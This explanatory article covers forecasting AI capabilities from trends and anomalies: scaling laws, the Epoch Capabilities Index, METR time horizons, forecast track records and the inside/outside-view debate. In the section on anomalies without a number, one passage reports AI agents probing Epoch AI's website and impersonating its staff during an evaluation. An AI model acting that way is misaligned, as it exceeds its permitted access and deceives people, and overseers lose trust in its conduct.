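# When Surprising Observations Should Override Trend Forecasts in AI Risk Assessment

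## What are the two kinds of evidence, and how can they conflict?

People who assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have to judge what future systems will be able to do, often years before anyone builds them. They can use two kinds of evidence. The first is the record of past systems, to which forecasters fit a curve that they extend into the future (trend extrapolation). The second is a single surprising observation, such as a model much stronger than its predecessors or an unexpected accident. Most new observations fall near the curve and don't conflict with the forecast. Occasionally one falls far from it, and forecasters have to decide how much that observation should count against years of data.

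OpenAI's model o1, released in December 2024, is a well-documented case. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, combines each model's scores on many tests into one number. From March 2023 to February 2025, the best conventional language models' scores rose roughly linearly, by about 6 points a year. When o1 came out, the trend line was at about 134, and the top of Epoch's 90% prediction interval for a new model was about 139. o1, one of the first "reasoning" models (models that work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering), scored almost 143, more than a year ahead of the trend. Epoch drew the line in hindsight, using scores as of September 2026 and some models newer than o1, so nobody had exactly this chart at the time. Anthropic had a similar result in April 2026, when its Claude Mythos Preview scored above the company's own earlier trend, though with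 wide error bars.

### Three trends

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its training data or the computing power behind it. The usual form is a power law:

$$L(x) = E + A\,x^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The variable $x$ is whatever the developer increases, which can be the number of adjustable parameters, the amount of data or the computing power. $E$ is the error that remains however large $x$ gets, $A$ sets the size of the removable part, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly that part shrinks. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, ten times the computing power leaves about 89% of the removable error, and halving that error takes roughly a million times the computing power. Developers fit the constants on small models and use them to predict a large model's error before paying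 to train it. The formula covers only error, so a forecaster who wants to know whether a model can write an exploit also needs a way to relate error to ability.

Growth in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is a cruder trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 finding by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that training compute had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. Six more years at that rate would multiply compute by over two million, and companies would have to pay for it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at about fourfold a year in 2026. Spending is a different quantity from training compute, but it is one of the things that limit it. A compute trend largely reflects how much compute companies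 chose to buy, so it can continue only as long as they can keep increasing their purchases at the same rate.

The time horizon measures ability more directly. It is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that an AI agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced it in the study by Kwa and colleagues. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, lasting from one second to 30 hours, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

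$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$t$ is the time the task takes a human. The fit gives $\beta$, which sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$, which sets where the fall is centred. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. For OpenAI's o3, it was about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter. If o3's was five times shorter, o3 would succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 22 minutes and, since the curve is symmetrical, on 20% of tasks that take about nine hours.

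Kwa and colleagues then plotted the logarithm of $h$ against release date and found a straight line. The horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, starting from about two seconds for GPT-2.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long the agent works. It also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. For a related reason, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns against treating the curve as a survival curve. Results across many tasks cannot distinguish an agent whose risk of failure changes as it works from a set of tasks that differ in difficulty.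 METR also marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because its suite has too few tasks that long, and the strongest recent models are reaching that range.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has a short useful life. Early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near the maximum, and in neither case can it rank them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the scale on which o1 stood out, gets around this by combining many benchmarks into a single capability score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method, which again rests on a logistic curve:

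$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope (unrelated to the $\alpha$ of the scaling law). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, about 145. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one.

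A computer searches for the capability and difficulty values that together best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided that other models took tests from both sets. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all predictions unchanged, so the data determine only relative positions. Epoch therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 143 is meaningful only in relation to other scores. Epoch AI notes that a gap of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched.

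The index has weaknesses that matter when interpreting a surprising score. Scores can shift slightly as new results arrive, even for old models. The top models' scores are the least certain because few benchmarks are hard enough to place them. A single score also doesn't show how a model is specialised. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. Anthropic's version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), adds the company's internal benchmarks, so its values are not comparable to the public ones.

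### Four explanations for a gap

A residual is the gap between an observation and what the trend predicted. o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model from September 2024, had a residual of about +4 points against the older ECI line, which is inside the 90% interval, while o1's residual of about +8 is outside it. An anomaly is an observation with an uncomfortably large residual, whatever its cause. There is no natural cutoff for how large the residual must be. Kwa and colleagues found an anomaly in o3, which lay above the long-run time-horizon trend with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that if the trend held, chance would produce a gap that large about six times in a thousand.

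Four explanations can account for an anomaly, and the next observation separates them. An example is o1's 8 points, with an old rate of 6 points a year and a comparable model six months later.

Under *ordinary scatter* the trend holds and o1 was a lucky draw. The next model should land near the old line, as likely below it as above, and more than a year should pass before ordinary progress catches up with o1. (A chart of record-setting models alone would hide this, because the ordinary models that followed would never appear on it.)

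A *measurement fault* means the observation is wrong or misleading, for instance because the answers leaked into the training data or the grading had errors. A careful re-test of the same model should shrink the residual. But if the benchmark is at fault, the next model's score may be distorted in the same way and seem to confirm the surprise.

After a *lasting jump*, the level has risen once and growth continues at the old rate, so the next two models are also about 8 points above the old line.

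With a *faster slope*, the growth rate has increased, so the residual widens. If growth were 14 points a year instead of 6, the residual would reach about 12 points after six months and 16 after a year.

When o1 appeared, all four explanations fitted the same +8 residual. Results from later models showed that the answer was a mixture. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both a one-off jump and a two- to threefold faster rate for reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined. The fourth, built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch's two fitted ECI lines allow a rough division of o1's residual. About 4.7 points come from the gap between the lines when reasoning models first appeared, 2 points from three months of faster growth, and the remaining 1.7 from o1's own scatter around the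 new line.

Forecasters call this a regime change, meaning a lasting change in the process that produces the data, after which the old trend no longer forecasts well. Lasting jumps and faster slopes are both signs of a regime change. To explain this one, Epoch points to several shifts that came within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power spent while the model answers.

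A change in how AI is measured can look like a change in AI itself. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-tested a set of models, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new suite is better, and the new doubling time is within the old one's margin of error. But a forecaster who saw only the two doubling times would have concluded that AI progress had sped up, even though most of the models behind them were the same.

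### Anomalies without a number

A score off the trend is the easiest anomaly to measure because it has a residual, the difference between the observed and predicted scores. A demonstration of something people thought out of reach usually has no residual. For example, testers outside Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more, which no other frontier model had done. The prior expectation was based on a record of failures, with no trend curve to compare the result against. One success proves that something is possible under the tested conditions, but it doesn't show how often or where else it would happen. The same model failed on a simulated industrial network.

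Incidents are different because nobody designed them as tests. In October 2026, during another organisation's evaluation, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. Comparing such an event with a trend in incident counts requires knowing how many agents were running, how much they were allowed to do, and how many similar events went unnoticed or unreported. A rising count may reflect more use or better reporting. A more severe incident may come from a model that misbehaves less often but has more access.

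### Keeping a dead trend, abandoning a sound one

A forecaster facing an anomaly can err by keeping a trend that has stopped working or by dropping one that still works. Ho and colleagues quantified both errors. Extending the capability trend from September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated the following year's capabilities. They chose that date deliberately, as close to the worst case, so this small miss gives some idea of how much error comes from relying on an outdated trend for twelve months.

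They built an automatic test for the opposite error. It fits one line before a breakpoint and another after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one to get a slope ratio. In simulated data with moderate noise, the test detected a true doubling of the growth rate within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. On the real record, the ratio was 1.95, just below the cutoff of 2, so the test did not flag the speed-up for which Epoch later found strong evidence. A lower cutoff would have caught it but would also have produced more false alarms.

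In risk assessment, the two errors have different consequences. Many AI companies' safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must take stronger precautions, and these take time to build. Kwa and colleagues estimated that on the long-run trend, AI would handle month-long software tasks around mid-2029. On the faster 2024–2025 trend, a date in 2027 or even late 2026 was about as likely as not. A company that wrongly keeps the slower trend could therefore cross a threshold about two years before its safeguards are due, and some of the resulting harm might be irreversible. But the faster trend rested on only seven models. A company that wrongly adopts it delays useful products, spends money on defences it does not yet need, and is less likely to be believed next time.

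The size of the second error depends on which explanation the forecaster adopts. A forecaster who mistakes scatter for a lasting jump of 8 ECI points will forecast 8 points too high from then on. If they instead mistake it for an increase in the slope from 6 to 14 points a year, their error will grow by 8 points every year.

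## How accurate have trend forecasts of AI progress been?

The accuracy of trend forecasts has depended on what was being forecast. Extrapolations of training loss, the error that scaling laws predict, have been accurate enough for companies to use them to plan very expensive training runs. Extrapolations of scores on particular tasks often fail. Forecasters correctly predicted that the time horizon would grow exponentially but got the rate wrong, and since 2025 it has grown faster than the standard extrapolation predicted.

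### Training loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI made this kind of forecasting common with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law in each of model size, training data and compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Based on the curves, they advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

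The curves fitted well, but the advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) of DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. One version of their fit was:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

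$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the formula, Gopher's limited size added about 0.05 to its loss and its limited data about 0.25, so making it larger would have reduced its loss by almost nothing. DeepMind then used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on most benchmarks.

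Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier error on a training setting, the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan's team had not adjusted to the length of each run. Pearce and Song (2024) later traced much of the discrepancy to the way Kaplan's team counted parameters, which matters most in small models. Neither problem was visible in the quality of the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI reconstructed the data behind Hoffmann's formula above and corrected its constants, but their version supported the same advice about balancing model size and data.

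The best-known advance prediction is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, using models that were each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and the result was very close. Conditions for forecasting were nearly ideal, because OpenAI used the same training recipe at every size and controlled the one quantity that varied.

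### Particular tasks

A developer who knows a future model's loss still has to work out what the model will be able to do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this second step works. They went back to 46 benchmark tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested a series of models in 2024. In the favourable case, performance on a task follows a simple curve:

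$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

Here $y$ is the score and $x$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text held back from training. For only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%), a suitable transformation of $x$ put the points on a straight line that a forecaster could extend. On the other 28, scores were too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

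Seemingly minor experimental choices could also change the trend. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, models trained on one body of text appeared to improve sooner on CoQA, a question-answering task, than models trained on another. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. They also compared two research groups' results on ten shared tasks, and the trends looked different on three. On CommonsenseQA, one group found a clean scaling law and the other found a curve that changed direction, perhaps because they formatted the task differently. On BoolQ, one group's data showed no trend because that group's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

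This is a poor record, but it comes from small models. Gadre and colleagues' largest model had about 7 billion parameters, and the second group's had 1 billion. A task that shows no trend among models that can barely attempt it may improve predictably in larger models. Averages are also much easier to predict. Gadre and colleagues found single tasks erratic, but they could predict the average error over a set of tasks from runs that used a twentieth of the compute. This is one reason to expect a composite such as the ECI to follow a smoother trend than the benchmarks in it.

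### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers have long argued about tasks on which scores stay flat and then rise sharply as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. One of its examples was arithmetic on two- or three-digit numbers, on which GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped. If many dangerous abilities behaved like this, trends would give no warning of them.

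Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer earns credit, the model's success rate is $p^{10}$.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of a perfect answer | Expected passes on a 100-question test |
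|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 11 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 35 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 90 |

The underlying ability rises by about ten points per row, but the test score stays near zero for the first three rows and then rises sharply. On a 100-question test, the models in the top two rows would often both score zero, although one is clearly better than the other. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics, one of which requires an exact match with the right answer. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jump in scores mostly disappeared.

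Changing the metric removes some jumps but not others, as Lourie and colleagues accept. Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even under graded metrics. An all-or-nothing score is also sometimes the one that matters. An exploit that is 90% correct usually doesn't work, so for an attacker the jump from useless to useful is real even if the component skills improved smoothly.

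Schaeffer's argument is still useful for forecasting, because anyone who measures the steps can predict the jump. OpenAI used a similar approach to forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by averaging the logarithm of the pass rate. In the ten-step example, the logarithm climbs steadily from about −6.9 to −0.1, even while the pass rate is near zero. OpenAI extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the forecast held for most difficulty levels, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The method only works for problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

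### Time horizons

Estimates of how fast the time horizon doubles have changed a good deal in twenty months:

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17 times |
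| November 2026 | recent models | about 110 days | 10 times |

The January rows come from METR's enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1. METR had not re-tested the oldest models on it, so the 196-day figure combines their scores from the old suite with newer models' scores from the new one. Estimates over shorter periods show faster doubling, as they would if progress were really accelerating. However, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old tasks, compared with 89 days on the enlarged suite.

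METR's next update was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), and the exponential growth continued. The doubling time was about 3.6 months, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

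We can use these numbers to roughly score the older forecasts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a horizon of one hour on the January suite. Extending the original 207-day trend from there gives about seven hours by September 2026. Kwa and colleagues' alternative trend, which doubles about every four months, gives about 27 hours. GPT-6 Astra was out by that September, with a horizon of about a work week, or 40 hours. The original trend was therefore too low by a factor of nearly six, and the faster one by a factor of about 1.5. Some of the difference may come from the change of tasks.

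Forecasts could also overestimate the pace of progress. In early 2025 there were decent arguments that companies would greatly scale up reinforcement learning and that time horizons would jump. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives a horizon of eight hours by August as an example of what that might have looked like. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump.

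In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, which shifts the trend line up on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and therefore the doubling time. METR may have introduced such an error by using stronger people to time the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for it.

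*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different benchmark and a language model's estimates of how long its tasks would take people, finds that time horizons double every 4.8 months, close to METR's rate. But it puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, roughly three times METR's estimate of 12 hours.

Equal doublings may not mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In the new fit, difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models moved through that easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. If Fithian is right, some of the growth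 in that period was easier to achieve, and if later models keep up the same doubling rate, they are improving faster than METR's chart suggests.

A bigger problem is that the time-horizon trend may predict later time horizons well and still be a poor forecast of what AI will do at work, including how much research gets done. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from ECI scores with data on how AI performs on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also argues that the gap is widening. The comparison is indirect, since it converts one index into another, and some tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible for anyone. But a gap in this direction is unsurprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained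 and a computer can grade them, and METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

### A forecast that lasted a few weeks

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made one of the clearest predictions. On 14 January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

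Forecasts depended heavily on which trend they extended. Starting from five hours in late November 2025, a doubling time of 207 days gives about 19 hours at the end of 2026. The two faster rates that METR published two weeks after the forecast give about 42 hours (doubling every 131 days) and 115 hours (doubling every 89 days).

METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The long-run trend would have put it at about 6.4 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her January forecasts much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

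The 12-hour estimate alone didn't justify such a large revision, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the old trend's 6.4. Cotra did not take the estimate literally and relied more on the underlying results. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Agents had also built a browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. With ten months to go, a median of 24 hours looked too low. She was more cautious about the consequences, and left her probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026 at about 10%.

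The work-week figure from November falls at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and well below her revised one. She was right to raise her forecast, but with a few weeks of the year left, she seems to have raised it too far. The comparison is rough because she was forecasting for tasks like those in METR's old suite, and METR has since added different ones.

### Why the newest points are the least certain

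To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. By February 2026, even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people doing only five of the 31, and the rest had estimated times.

Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the data and the shape of the curve determines the answer. Rearranging METR's logistic formula gives:

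$$h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the longest tasks take 20 hours and a model solves 75% of them. Its horizon is 60 hours if the slope $\beta$ is 1, and 180 hours if the slope is 0.5. If it solves exactly half of them, the fraction in the bracket is 1, so the horizon is 20 hours whatever the slope.

METR (2026) tested how much such choices affected Opus 4.6, then its top-scoring model. When an analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, which was better than its real performance, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, and a gentler curve takes longer to fall to 50%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon to about 7 hours, largely because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of machine-learning tasks. The same change made a difference of 5 to 10%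 for most other models. Noise in the task lengths probably inflates the top estimates too, since the tasks that look longest are often ones whose length has been overestimated. METR's rough correction would lower frontier horizons by about 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible.

This is a problem for anyone watching for anomalies, because a new anomaly is almost always the newest point. Adding longer tasks to the suite can narrow the confidence interval. For Opus 4.5, the top of the interval was 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite and 2.3 times on the enlarged one. But for Opus 4.6, a few months later, it was back up to 5.5 times.

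### Can people beat the projection?

Cotra adjusted a trend by judgement. A small study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared judgement with projections more systematically. People on CSET's crowd-forecasting site, Foretell, forecast quantities such as trade figures, visas and government spending, and a standard algorithm projected the same quantities from past data. CSET measured errors as a fraction of the width of the projection's 95% interval.

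The projection for trade between the United States and China in 2020 was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd's mean forecast was $510 billion, and the true figure was $560 billion. As a fraction of the interval's width, the crowd's error was about 0.3 and the projection's was 0.5. Over 16 questions, the mean errors were 0.34 for the crowd and 0.56 for the projections. The crowd did better on eight questions, the projections did better on three, and the other five were close to ties.

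The projections were also overconfident. Across 16 questions, fewer than one outcome on average should fall outside a 95% interval, but at least two missed the projection by more than the interval's whole width. One was the share of software engineering jobs that allowed remote work. The obvious explanation is the pandemic, which people knew about but which an algorithm fitted to earlier years could not take into account.

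The study had only sixteen questions, and forecasters could have seen part of the data for some of them before answering. None of the quantities measured AI capability. The crowd also wrongly expected the US Defense Department's spending on AI to rise well above the projection, when it came in below. The study is modest evidence that people improve on a projection when they know about something that isn't in the historical data, and weaker evidence that they can spot a turn in a trend from the trend alone.

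### What makes a trend strong evidence

The number of points matters, and so does the time they cover. If $n$ points are spread evenly over a period $T$ and scatter around the line by a typical amount $s$, the standard error of the slope is approximately:

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{s\sqrt{12}}{T\sqrt{n}}$$

A forecaster who keeps only the more recent half of the data halves both the time span $T$ and the number of data points $n$, which makes the uncertainty in the slope about 2.8 times larger. Trends fitted only to data since 2024 lose precision in this way, even when the recent data are more relevant. Errors in the slope then compound over the forecast period. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which implies growth of between about 23 and 113 times over two years.

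A trend is also a more reliable guide if forecasters know what drives it. Nobody has a full theory of why training loss follows a power law, but developers choose the inputs and can repeat the experiment at small scale. The time-horizon chart plots progress against the date, which stands in for compute, data, money and research ideas. The line will stay straight only while their combined effect grows at a steady rate. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because it sees no sign of a slowdown. But the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, and METR notes that tiny differences in the data would give very different ceilings. Past points therefore can't show when growth will slow, though information about the inputs, such as companies' spending on compute, might.

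Finally, the measure must distinguish between models. METR's old suite had trouble doing this at the top of its range, and one of the new open-ended tasks has trouble at the bottom. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. Because every model scored zero, the results can't be used to estimate a trend.

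## Why do some forecasters trust trends and others trust surprises?

Forecasters who agree on all the data can still disagree about what to do when a new model falls far from the trend line. Some ask how often similar surprises have mattered, while others ask what caused this one. Psychologists studied both habits long before AI had a capability trend, and people who argue about AI forecasts have borrowed the psychologists' terms.

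### Inside and outside views

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision-making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. As Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*, Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Fox's own estimate minutes earlier had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years to finish the book, which nobody used.

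Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blamed overly optimistic forecasts on the inside view, in which a forecaster reasons from the details of the case, such as the plan, the likely obstacles and the progress so far. A forecaster who takes the outside view sets most of those details aside and looks at how a group of similar cases (the reference class) turned out.

A lot of evidence shows that inside views tend to be optimistic. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, even though the researchers had asked for realistic estimates late in the year. For large projects, *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports average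 cost overruns of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. If bad data were the main problem, forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low, and the errors should have shrunk as methods improved.

Planners also understate costs on purpose to win approval, so some of this error is not poor judgement. The Sydney Opera House cost 1,400% more than its published budget. According to the architect's son, that budget was a figure chosen for political reasons, about an eighth of the real one, and the true overrun was about 100%. An AI company's forecasts about its own products could be wrong for either reason.

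Flyvbjerg's remedy is to choose a class of past projects, work out the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project within it. This means moving the best guess towards the class average and widening the range around it. Kahneman allows for adjustment afterwards. Fox thought the textbook team was slightly below average, so its forecast should have been slightly worse than the class average. But Flyvbjerg accepts that the method can miss outcomes with no precedent, and that a good class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies.

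Flyvbjerg and colleagues explicitly include extrapolating current trends in the inside view, so trusting a trend is different from taking the outside view. Kahneman's team extrapolated when they projected the pace of their first two chapters forward, and those chapters turned out to be the easy ones. Someone who extends METR's time-horizon line is doing something similar, though with far more data. To take an outside view of that line, a forecaster would look at how long comparable exponential trends in other technologies lasted before they bent.

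It's also unclear in which direction the bias would skew an AI forecast. Most of the people in these studies were predicting their own work, and they were too optimistic about how soon they would finish. A forecaster watching other people's models has no plan of their own to be optimistic about. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of time horizons, for example, turned out to be too low.

### Hanson's base rates and Yudkowsky's reply

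The economist Robin Hanson was early to apply the distinction to AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of checking how long similar ones took. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist on AI risk, answered that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. Fox's reference class had been obvious before anyone wanted a particular answer from it, but a forecaster who invents a class after forming an opinion tends to pick one that supports it. Hanson replied that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it, much as simple linear models often beat expert judgement even though the world isn't linear.

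Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at greater length in 2008, in blog posts that became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself might go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful with little warning. Hanson put the chance of that at under 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was over 10%.

Hanson's best argument was a historical case. He imagined a company whose tools improve one another so quickly that it could eventually take over most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools for building better tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few teams have ever had such a head start, yet Engelbart's team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced almost nobody.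 Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community. If that is right, an impressive model is normally one contribution among many, and competitors will soon learn from it.

Hanson's base rates also suggested that AI was a long way off. He had asked researchers how far their subfields had come in twenty years, and they typically answered 5 or 10% of the way to human-level ability, AI Impacts reports in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because most innovation comes in many small steps. His timeline looks much too long now that AI agents can finish software tasks that take a person a work week. The claim about small steps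 has held up better, since reasoning models sped up progress but several companies had them within months.

Yudkowsky accepted the evidence about students and their deadlines but objected that it doesn't transfer to every kind of problem. In the 2008 debate, he distinguished three kinds. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before anyone has launched one, because they can predict each part precisely. Homework and building projects resemble many earlier ones, so past results are the best guide. But when the causes themselves change, he argued, neither precise calculation nor the outside view works, and the most anyone can do is reason about the new causes and draw loose conclusions without numbers. He called this the weak inside view.

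Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, produced that trend. If AI systems that think a million times faster took over the design work, he said, progress should speed up, though he would not say by how much. He said a century of data on human engineers would be no reason to doubt the speedup.

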